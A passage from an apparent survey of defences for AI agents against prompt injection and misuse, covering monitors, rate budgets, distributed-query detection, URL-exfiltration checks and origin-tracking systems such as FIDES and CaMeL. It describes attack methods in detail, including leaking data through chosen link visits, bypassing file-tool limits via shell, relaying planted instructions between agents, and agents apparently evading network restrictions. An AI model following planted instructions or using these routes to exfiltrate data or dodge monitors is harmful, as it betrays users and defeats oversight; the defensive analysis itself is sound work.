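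It's unclear how much the structural check would achieve alone. Without the written rules, the F1 score fell only from 0.965 to 0.908, but the score also varied between language models, so a model was probably still judging the sessions. In a test at a technology company, the full system caught 132 of 140 attacks that disturbed the workflow of a tool for finding software vulnerabilities. That workflow suits a template very well because its five stages have a fixed order, which a general assistant's work lacks.

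*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds a different kind of metadata, the origin of each argument. The system records whether a value such as an email address came from the user's request, a trusted source like the contact list, or an untrusted one like an incoming email. If a planted instruction makes the agent use the attacker's address, that address still comes from an untrusted source, however the instruction is worded. Across three ways of phrasing the planted instructions, the system blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of the attacks.

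The system first classifies each action from the sequence of calls and the origins of the arguments. Unlike a pure template, this classifier also trains on known attacks. In unclear cases, the system checks a list of previously used values, then uses a language model to compare the action with the request. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system blocked 96.8% of attacks and 3.6% of harmless sessions, and it used the language model for only 3.1% of actions.

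The system blocked far more harmless sessions on the original tasks of AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. It blocked 35.6% of harmless sessions and 90.9% of attacks, even though the agents and tools were the same as in training. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about 5% of the blocked sessions would be real attacks, compared with about 35% on the earlier benchmark.

The difference came partly from how users phrased their requests. In the original tasks, a user might say "pay the bill in this file" without giving the account number, so the legitimate number has the same origin as one planted by an attacker. Users in the training data more often gave at least one such detail themselves. High tool coverage did not make up for this change in phrasing.

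Origins are also harder to record than call counts, because the agent's own language model generates the record. Sequeira and colleagues check this record against the source texts, but concede that an attacker might still influence it. They also expect problems with mimicry, where an attack follows a normal sequence and appears to fit the request. A forged invoice that looks real could produce such an attack.

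### Detecting failures while the agent runs

Similar monitors can detect agents that fail without any attacker, for example by repeating themselves or losing track of the task. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors on healthy runs only. At each step, the monitors use the type of action, the length of the output, any error, and a crude numerical summary of the text based on three-character sequences. The main monitor predicts the next step from the previous ones and adds its prediction errors to a running sum like the one in the entropy detector. This takes about 200 microseconds per step.

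Dubey introduced faults into nine sets of live runs and compared how often the monitor detected them. The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops. It caught at least 55% of cascading tool errors in seven of the sets, but only 17% in the other two. It also caught between 66% and 86% of sudden goal changes in four of the five sets that contained them.

Corrupted content was much harder to catch, because an agent given the wrong document may carry on as usual. The monitor caught at most 20% of wrong documents and at most 50% of malformed data. Extra checks on the results, such as whether the data were well formed and relevant to the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%, but they would still miss a plausible wrong number.

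These monitors also don't transfer between models without recalibration, because normal behavior depends on the agent's model as well as its tools. One calibrated on a Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.527 on a Llama model doing the same tasks, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885.

A language-model judge caught 54.8% of failures in one set of runs, with a false-positive rate of 5.2%. It caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of cases of corrupted agent context. The monitor caught every case of corrupted context.

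In another comparison, simple checks did better than the monitor. They recomputed the agent's stated total from the tool results and looked for every required call. They caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in those runs, but they still caught 93% in a later set, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Such checks only work for tasks whose correct steps are known in advance.

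A high detection rate for faults is weak evidence that a detector will catch hijacks. Faulty agents tend to produce errors and repetition, some of which a limit on call rates could also stop. But an agent may function normally while following an attacker's instructions. It can send a file with one valid call, receive a normal confirmation and return to the user's task.

The running sum also needs time to build up. On a set of failed runs from another project, Dubey's main monitor caught 51% of failures that continued for at least nine steps after the first error, and none of those that ended within three steps. In AgentDrift, partial and delayed hijacks last one or two steps.

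## Rates, volumes and repeated attempts

A gate can treat a high rate of calls or attempts as a sign of attack, or it can enforce a budget that limits how many are allowed. High volume has helped to expose real attacks, but plenty of legitimate software is just as fast. A budget works even when every attempt looks ordinary, though attackers can often get a larger one by opening more accounts.

### How a budget limits repeated attempts

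If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.5%, so the defences stop 199 out of 200 attempts. An attacker who can try 200 times will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. A limit of ten attempts per account reduces this to about 5%, but an attacker with 20 accounts still gets 200 attempts, which brings the chance back to about 63%.

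When p is small, the overall chance depends almost entirely on the product of n and p, so a lower limit on attempts can make up for a weaker gate. A defender could keep that chance below 5% by allowing ten attempts at p = 0.5% or 102 attempts at p = 0.05%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If only one text in 200 works and the gate always treats the same text the same way, sending one text 200 times has only a 0.5% chance of success. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The formula gives the chance of a first success, and p, the chance that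 each attempt succeeds, may be much higher after that.

A budget can also count only blocked attempts, which spares most honest users. If a provider locks an account after ten blocks, an attacker with p = 0.5% still has only about a 5% chance of succeeding first. An honest user who sends 100 inputs through a gate with a 1% false-positive rate has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of reaching ten blocks, if false alarms are independent. They won't be independent for someone who writes about security all day. Shire and Kim's detector flagged about a third of harmless security prompts, and at that rate such a user would lose the account after about 30 inputs.

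Account budgets do little against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account. If 200 people's agents each read the same planted web page once, with an independent 0.5% chance of being hijacked, the attacker has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one. Even a limit of one attempt per account wouldn't prevent this. The provider would have to count attempts by source, such as the website or the sender of an email, and attackers can replace those too.

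### Caps on calls, spending and loops

An operator can also cap what the agent does, such as how many calls it makes per task, how much money it spends, or how often it repeats the same call. The gate needs only a counter and, to recognise repeats, a hash of the arguments. A payment agent with a limit of $200 a day can lose at most $200 a day, however persuasive a planted instruction is. A cap on the number of calls does not prevent harm that takes only one call, such as forwarding a confidential contract.

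The counter has to cover everything that acts on the agent's behalf. If an agent can start 20 helper agents with 10 calls each, the real limit is 200 calls.

Loop checks work better against accidents than against attackers, who can make every call slightly different. A cap on total steps also stops loops in which the calls vary, but it has to be high enough for the longest legitimate task. A cap that suits summarising five emails would stop a large programming job before it was finished.

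Some limits raise an alert without blocking further calls, so someone still has to respond. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* describes such a rule for Amazon's model-hosting service. The rule fires when one identity has made at least 500 calls to one model. A hard cap at 500 would stop the calls immediately, but it would also cut off a legitimate application on a busy day.

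Caps on each account work best against attackers who use their accounts heavily. The campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies varied enormously in how heavily they used each account. The last column of the table is the average calculated from the other figures.

| Company | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | 1 day | about 850 |
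| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

A cap of 100 exchanges per account per day would have cut Alibaba's peak from nearly 3 million to about 350,000, unless Alibaba had opened about 30,000 accounts to get around the cap. The average Moonshot or Xiaomi account would never have reached the cap.

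Banning accounts has the same weakness. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on such campaigns. According to CyberInsider, it describes companies spreading requests over pools of accounts and switching routes automatically when a provider blocks one.

A per-account budget of attempts is therefore effective only if new accounts are hard to get. If each attempt has a p = 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average for one success, or 20 accounts at ten attempts each. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, which should make additional accounts harder to get.

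### Attacks noticed through volume

The clearest public case of volume exposing an attack dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group posed as security testers and split its work into tasks that each looked legitimate. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second. Anthropic reports that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't identify the measurement that led to detection. The attack seems to have been easier to recognise from prolonged activity than from individual requests, but it was detected only after the campaign was under way.

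Volume also helped expose the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, in which AI labs collected Claude's answers to train their own models. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looked harmless on its own, but variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also had synchronised timing and shared payment methods, which can both be detected without reading a prompt. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers similar campaigns. One used more than 100,000 prompts to get Google's Gemini to reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed.

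The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, is a weaker example. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent system carried out tens of thousands of actions. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that used a language model to sort security signals, and the correlation between those signals revealed the breach. Volume alone might not have been enough. A later timeline, which Elastic summarised, reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, puts the duration at four and a half days, which works out to fewer than three actions a minute, slower than many ordinary agents.

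Other intrusions have been much faster in short bursts. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion into Amazon's cloud service that made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds, or about 400 per second. No human could type that fast, but an ordinary script could, so the speed shows that the calls were automated but not that they were hostile.

Large volumes can also go unrecognised for a long time. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans on a public web-security service that may have come from AI agents. The agents apparently used the service to get around restrictions on their internet access. The activity dates back to at least March 2026, and possibly to November 2025, but the researchers published their findings only in September 2026. Over those months, the scans average about 100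 a day.

### Harmless traffic that arrives in bursts

Practical rate rules often have low thresholds. Elastic's rule *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* fires when a single identity uses the AWS command line to make more than five different discovery calls within ten seconds. These calls list or describe what exists in a cloud account, which helps intruders find their way around. Elastic rates the alert as low severity and warns that inventory scripts, monitoring systems and security scanners can also trigger it. An agent asked to document a company's cloud systems probably would too.

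The false-positive rate of such rules is hard to predict because it depends on how bursty legitimate agent traffic is, as well as on its average rate, and there is little public data on burstiness. Suppose an agent averages two calls every ten seconds. If the calls arrive independently at a steady rate, about 1.7% of ten-second windows contain more than five. If the agent instead makes no calls in four windows out of five and averages ten in the fifth, the overall average is the same, but about 19% of windows contain more than five. The second pattern is probably closer to how agents work, because they pause while the model writes and may then run several calls at once.

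Elastic suggests checking whether the identity behind an alert belongs to documented automation. This removes many false alarms, but a hijacked agent still uses its normal identity. If the operator has exempted that identity from the rule, the rule will not flag what the attacker does through the agent.

### Near-duplicate queries in an account's history

A detector can also count how many similar queries an account sends. This method, called stateful detection, began as a defence for image classifiers. To make a classifier mislabel a picture, an attacker who can't see inside the classifier typically changes the picture slightly, observes the answer and adjusts the next attempt. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries. Most of these look nearly identical, so the detector compares each new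 query with earlier ones and flags close matches.

The original version compared queries only within each account, so attackers could evade it by using several accounts. A later system, Blacklight, compares every query with a shared database of past queries. It computes hashes from small sections of each image and flags a query that shares too many hashes with an earlier one. The check is meaning-blind because it doesn't depend on identifying what the image shows.

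Legitimate traffic can be just as repetitive. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note that consecutive frames from a security camera may look like an attack. They added a second check, which looks at how the classifier's answers change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the answers are correlated in a way that Lee and colleagues don't expect from ordinary camera footage. In their tests, the added check kept the false-positive rate to at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system.

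Adaptive attackers can also find the detector's similarity threshold by trial and error, making the next query a little more different each time one is rejected. Li and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against a similar system. Their own defence reduced the success rate to 4% by linking each query to the most similar earlier one and examining the pattern of the whole sequence.

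Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, adapted this idea to language models. Their detector looks for series of related questions meant to extract an application's hidden instructions. It caught 91% to 100% of attacks in mixed traffic, with false-positive rates of up to 3.4%. At the highest rate, if one case in 1,000 were an attack, only about 3% of alerts would be real. The detector compares embeddings and runs a classifier on each prompt's text, so it isn't meaning-blind. It works within a single session and doesn't cover attackers who coordinate several accounts.

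Agents also make similarity checks harder, because each call to the model usually repeats the conversation so far. Consecutive calls are therefore near-duplicates even when nothing is wrong, so a detector would have to compare only the new text in each call.

### Campaigns spread across many accounts

When an attacker spreads queries thinly enough across accounts, no single account has an unusual history. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether a provider could still detect a distillation campaign by looking for unusual groups of accounts. Khilar developed the monitors on one million real chat messages and tested them once on 17 later weeks not used to design them. The simulated campaigns sent about 1,640 queries a week from 50 accounts, or about 33 per account, as many as a typical user sends.

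The monitors convert every query into an embedding and summarise each account's topics. They compare these summaries with traffic from the previous four weeks and look for groups of accounts that differ from it in the same way. They raise an alarm if a group stands out more than almost any harmless group did in past weeks. The monitors are only partly meaning-blind because they rely on embeddings, but they do not judge what the user intends.

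In the 17 test weeks, three versions of the group monitor caught a simple campaign of mathematics questions in 86%, 97% and 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined each account separately had caught almost nothing in the development weeks. When ordinary users' prompts replaced half of the campaign's queries, two of the three group monitors caught none of the campaigns. The third still caught 57%, because it considers only the direction in which an account's topics differ from normal, not how far.

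These results don't show that group monitoring would work for a large provider. The attacker controlled 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts, whereas an attacker with 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts would control 0.05%. When the attacker's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably with few false alarms.

The main difficulty at this scale was finding the right accounts. In larger simulated populations, the attacker's accounts would still have crossed the threshold as a group, but the monitor selected other accounts. Evidence linking accounts, such as shared payment details, could therefore help a lot. When Khilar gave the system 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. However, this test used idealised thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

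Group monitors also flag harmless coordination. For example, a company comparing AI models can send queries that look like those of a company copying them. When Khilar simulated a customer running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts, the three monitors raised alarms in 87% to 100% of weeks.

A patient attacker can also distort what the monitor treats as normal. Khilar simulated campaigns that grew gradually during the weeks used to set the thresholds. This cut the most robust monitor's detection rate from 98% to 32%, and another's from 80% to 2%. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older traffic for comparison.

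Hiding did reduce the attacker's gains. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign and measured how much its mathematics improved. Campaigns that evaded every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement from an easily detected one. This is weak evidence about real distillation, since it comes from one small model and one benchmark.

### Campaigns that match real users

Better statistics can't separate a campaign from harmless users if their queries follow the same distribution. Khilar's argument can be put in terms of recall R and the false-positive rate F, both measured per week. Suppose that in a share q of ordinary weeks, a group of real users sends queries with the same distribution as the campaign's. A test that detects the campaign with probability R must also raise an alarm with probability R when this harmless group appears. The false-positive rate is therefore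 at least qR, which means that

R ≤ F / q

If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of them overall, the test can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. If the group appears in half of all weeks, the limit is 2%. To catch more, the provider has to accept more false alarms or find other evidence, such as payment records. A similar limit applies to single inputs when an attack and an innocent request have the same wording.

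Relays come closest to this situation. Anthropic found that Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Real users had written the requests, so they looked genuine. Khilar considers relays the hardest case but didn't simulate them. A relay might still leave traces if it mixed several customers' conversations in one account or forwarded only the most valuable requests.

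An attacker without customers has to imitate ordinary traffic, which limits how many useful answers they can collect. In Khilar's data, 1.48% of ordinary queries were useful for learning mathematics. At that rate, a campaign of 1,640 queries a week could include about 290 useful ones over twelve weeks while exactly matching normal traffic. Khilar calculates that it could add only about 51 more before an ideal test could detect the difference. This extra allowance grows with the square root of the total number of queries, so doubling it takes four times as many queries. Khilar assumes that the provider already knows which accounts to watch, so the allowance is probably larger in practice.

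Khilar also proposes an active test, in which the provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that reassigned its work. But it also flagged harmless teams with automatic backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time, and the full test took twelve weeks.

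## Fixed rules on what an agent may do

A fixed rule can stop a hijacked agent from causing harm even when the hijacking goes undetected, because it blocks the harmful action itself. The strongest rules track where data came from, and in some benchmarks they have stopped every attack. However, strict rules also block a lot of legitimate work, and an attacker may find a route they don't cover.

### Removing an outcome

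Suppose a planted email persuades an agent to email a contract to an outsider. If the mail software delivers only to the user's colleagues, the contract won't reach the outsider, however the attacker words the planted email. A detector, by contrast, has to recognise either the planted email or the agent's attempt to send the contract as an attack, and the attacker can keep rewriting the email until one version gets through.

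This holds only if the rule covers every way the agent could produce the outcome. A rule that only restricts email doesn't stop the agent from using a browser to paste the same contract into a web form.

OpenAI reports that input filters usually miss fully developed attacks and argues for limiting what a manipulated agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker whom some customers will deceive. The employer can't prevent every deception, but it can cap the refunds the worker can give.

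### Matching and parsing commands

The weakest rules compare a command's text with a pattern. Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Users can let an agent run any command that starts with certain text. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written such a rule. It also found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is hardly narrower than allowing every command, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands skip its classifier.

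Patterns also fail because one line can contain several commands. A rule that allows anything starting with a file-listing command would also allow that command followed by one that uploads the files. Lists of forbidden words can miss a forbidden command because a shell accepts many spellings of it.

Parsing the command line first solves much of this. A parser splits the line as the shell would, into the programs it starts, their arguments, and the files they read or write. The gate then checks each part, so it would find the upload command anywhere in the line. It blocks the whole line if any part breaks a rule or the parser can't work out what that part does.

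A parser identifies the programs that a command starts, but not what they will do. The software developer Simon Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before testing. The command looks routine, but the helper steals data. To prevent that, the operator has to limit which files and network connections the program can reach.

Those limits have to apply to every tool. Willison also describes a 2025 attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which the file-reading tools would not open a file of passwords. The agent printed the file with a shell command instead.

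### Schemas for arguments

A schema specifies which arguments a tool accepts. For a payment tool, it might require an amount between 0 and 200 dollars and a recipient from the user's saved payees. The software rejects any other call before the tool runs. An attacker could still make the agent pay the wrong saved payee, but couldn't add a new account.

How much a schema protects depends on how many values it allows. An argument with k possible values can carry at most log₂ k bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice among eight payees carries at most three bits, while a free-text field can hold an entire contract.

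*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a Microsoft system called FIDES. If the agent needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, a separate model without tools can read the email and return only yes or no. An instruction planted in the email might make the answer wrong, but it can influence the agent's next step by only one bit. Further questions would give the attacker more bits.

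### Permitted tools and destinations

A list of permitted tools blocks whole kinds of action, and the list can differ for each task. In one defence that Costa and colleagues tested, a model chooses the tools that the user's request needs before the agent reads any outside data, and the agent can't use any others. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this reduced successful injections from 152 to 20. An attacker can still misuse any tool that the task requires.

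A list of permitted destinations limits where data can go, but it fails if an attacker can receive data at one of them. Willison's weblog describes several cases. Antigravity's default list included a service that lets anyone record the requests sent to it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect to Anthropic's own servers, so researchers had it upload a user's files there under an attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a similar attack. Salesforce's list still included an expired domain, which researchers registered.

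### OpenAI's check on links

When an agent opens a web address, the website receives the full address, including any data the agent has added to it. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction for the agent to add private data to an address on the attacker's site. The user may not notice, because loading an image is enough to send the data.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent fetch a web address automatically only if an independent index already contains that exact address. A crawler builds the index by recording public addresses as a search engine would, without access to any user's conversations. If an address is not in the index, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and waits for approval.

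The rule works because the crawler that built the index never had access to the user's data. If a planted instruction tells the agent to fetch an address that ends in the user's phone number, the index almost certainly doesn't contain that address, so the agent won't fetch it automatically, however the instruction is worded.

OpenAI decided that a list of trusted domains would not be enough. Many reputable sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted domain can lead to an attacker's site. People also visit far more sites than such a list could cover, so a strict list would cause frequent warnings that users would learn to click through.

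The guarantee covers only data that leaks unnoticed through the address itself. A page that passes the check may still contain lies or planted instructions.

### What the choice of address reveals

An agent that may only visit indexed pages can still leak data through which pages it visits. An attacker could get many ordinary pages into the index, assign each one a meaning, and have the agent visit the pages that match the user's data. The Embrace The Red blog post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that 36 pages are enough for the letters and digits, and that a larger website probably has that many in the index already.

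If the attacker can observe visits to N addresses, one fetch to any of them can distinguish N possibilities and so carries at most log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for a million addresses. The size of the whole index doesn't matter, because addresses the attacker can't observe don't count towards N.

With 36 addresses to choose from, each fetch can leak up to 5.2 bits, so ten fetches could reveal a ten-character password of lower-case letters and digits. With a million addresses, three fetches would be enough. The rule still makes theft much slower, because a single fetch to an unrestricted address could leak the whole password and much more.

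Embrace The Red suggests stopping the agent from fetching the same address twice in a session. This alone would barely reduce how much an attacker could learn. If the attacker knows the order of the requests, ten fetches from a set of 36 addresses can carry 51.7 bits with repeats and 49.7 without. If the requests arrive in an unpredictable order, the maximum without repeats falls to 27.9 bits. But an attacker could make up for both restrictions by using more addresses. Capping the number of fetches limits the leak more directly, because m fetches from N addresses can carry at most m log₂ N bits.

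The index also has to stay outside the attacker's control during the conversation. A similar rule let Claude's web-fetching tool open exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, but it also allowed links on pages Claude had already fetched. Willison (2026) described how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited this with a website that generated new links as the agent moved through it. The agent followed links letter by letter to spell out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

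### Checking outputs for known secrets

A gate can also check a model's answer for known secrets before sending it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared this check with other defences. A chatbot's instructions contained three secrets, including a login token, and an attacking model tried to extract them, improving its prompts over up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. Both the attacker and the chatbot used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

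Five defences failed when used alone. The attacker obtained nearly everything by round 39 against filters on the user's input, and by round 49 against an instruction never to reveal secrets. The longest-lasting of the five repeated the security rules at both ends of the prompt and held until round 277. The hard-coded output check blocked any answer containing a piece of the instructions, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The exact total is unclear because the study describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.

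However, this test could hardly have found a leak that the check missed, because the scoring program also looked for exact matches. An answer that gave a secret in Base64, or spelled it out one character at a time, could pass the check and then be scored as no leak. The attacking model chose its next prompts using the same score, so the search didn't reward encoded leaks either. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses encoded and paraphrased leaks. The result shows that the check blocks exact copies, but secrets may still have leaked in other forms.

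The study also tested removing only the output check. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, and a complete secret would have scored 0.30. By this measure, the other defences together kept any secret from leaking in full. The lead authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's products.

Exact matching would also miss a secret split across several answers. Decoding common formats before the comparison would catch more leaks, but not paraphrases or translations. The check also needs a list of what to protect, which is practical for login tokens but not for everything private in an inbox. It's safer to keep the secret away from the model. Deep and colleagues recommend moving sensitive operations to separate software, which can use the token without showing it to the model.

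### Tracking where data came from

A rule can also depend on where data came from. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, track the origin of data as an agent works and check it before each tool call. They use this information to enforce rules, while Agent-Sentry passes similar information to a classifier.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result inherits the stricter labels, so anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a summary of both.

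The basic policies use these labels to set two rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision rests on trusted data. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule doesn't prevent a hijacking, but it keeps a hijacked agent from showing data to anyone who wasn't already allowed to read it.

If an ordinary agent followed these rules, reading one outside email would make all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES and CaMeL avoid this by dividing the work between two models, a design that Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted data.

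Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner has the software store the emails in a variable, which the planner can refer to by name but can't read. The quarantined model writes the summary into another variable, and the planner passes that to the messaging tool without reading it. An instruction planted in the emails could make the summary wrong, but it couldn't change the recipient or add a tool call.

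*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner writes the whole task as a Python program using only trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. FIDES is more flexible because its planner may read a variable's contents, but the rules then restrict what the planner can do.

These guarantees don't cover every way to leak information. In FIDES, someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about private data. The guarantees also don't apply if the attacker can change something the system trusts, such as a tool's description.

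### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, after excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Twenty-one succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none succeeded with the rules on. But the researchers had marked as untrusted every type of data the benchmark's attacks target. An operator has no list of what attackers will target and might trust data that an attacker can change.

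The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average across the four areas, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, the ordinary agent with rules 42%, and the ordinary agent without rules 84%. Some of FIDES's failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Others occurred because the model confused variables or made unnecessary calls, so better models should reduce them. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

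In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against attacks that a language model repeatedly rewrote, guided only by which versions had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a detector that reads content, from zero to 28.0%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. According to Ma and colleagues, rewording an injection can't defeat CaMeL's tracking if its policies are correct.

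Progent, which allows only tool calls that fit a policy based on the user's request, reduced task completion less, by at most 7 percentage points, but 7.7% of the rewritten attacks succeeded against it on GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT combines similar restrictions with a language model that checks for instructions that conflict with the user's task. Rewriting the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%. Ma and colleagues found that their attack generally worked better against system-level defences that rely partly on a learned component.

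Rules are hardest to write when the user lets outside content decide what to do, for example by asking the agent to complete everything on an online to-do list. Without a defence, the benchmark's original attack succeeded in 87.5% of such cases on GPT-4o-mini. Progent, DRIFT and an origin-tracking system called ROPE kept attack success rates to at most 11% for every type of request. But for many of these open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data, which blocked the attacker's instruction but also prevented the agent from completing most to-do lists.

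### When one agent instructs another

Data can lose its untrusted label when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applications to a coworker on Slack. One agent retrieved the applications from a database, a coordinator agent had them summarised, and the third agent sent the summary.

The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. It reached the third agent inside the coordinator's message, which that agent treated as a trusted request. The agent sent the summary to the colleague but also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The system as a whole failed to keep untrusted data away from its planners, even though each agent had done so for its own.

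Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0.0% with separate channels. Since so few attacks succeeded even before the channels were separated, the benchmark's attacks seem to have rarely exploited this weakness, but an attacker who knew about it could target it directly. The separate channels also reduced task completion, but only modestly for the strongest models.

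### Asking the user

Many systems ask the user for approval when a rule would otherwise block an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that origin tracking should get credit for reducing these requests. An ordinary agent without these rules may have to request approval for every consequential action. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across all completed tasks, compared with 19 for FIDES. With no approvals, FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks and the ordinary agent 24.3%.

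Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a planner that takes the rules into account when it chooses its steps. It completed 59.1% of tasks without approval. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, for example, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions.

On AgentDojo, however, the claim that no attack succeeds assumes that users would reject harmful actions. Anthropic's data suggest that they often wouldn't. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after at least 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but this decline fits the idea that repeated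 requests wear people down.

Fewer requests should therefore make each one more effective. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they examine larger decisions more closely. But approving a whole email at once, as Prudentia allows, makes a mistake more harmful. If one of the ten jobs came from an attacker, one careless click would make the agent treat it as trusted.

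### Lost functions and gaps in the rules

A strict rule with no approval step removes functions. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting intended for people and organisations with sensitive data. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and disables ChatGPT's deep research and agent modes. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it prevents all data leaks, because connected apps may still provide a route.

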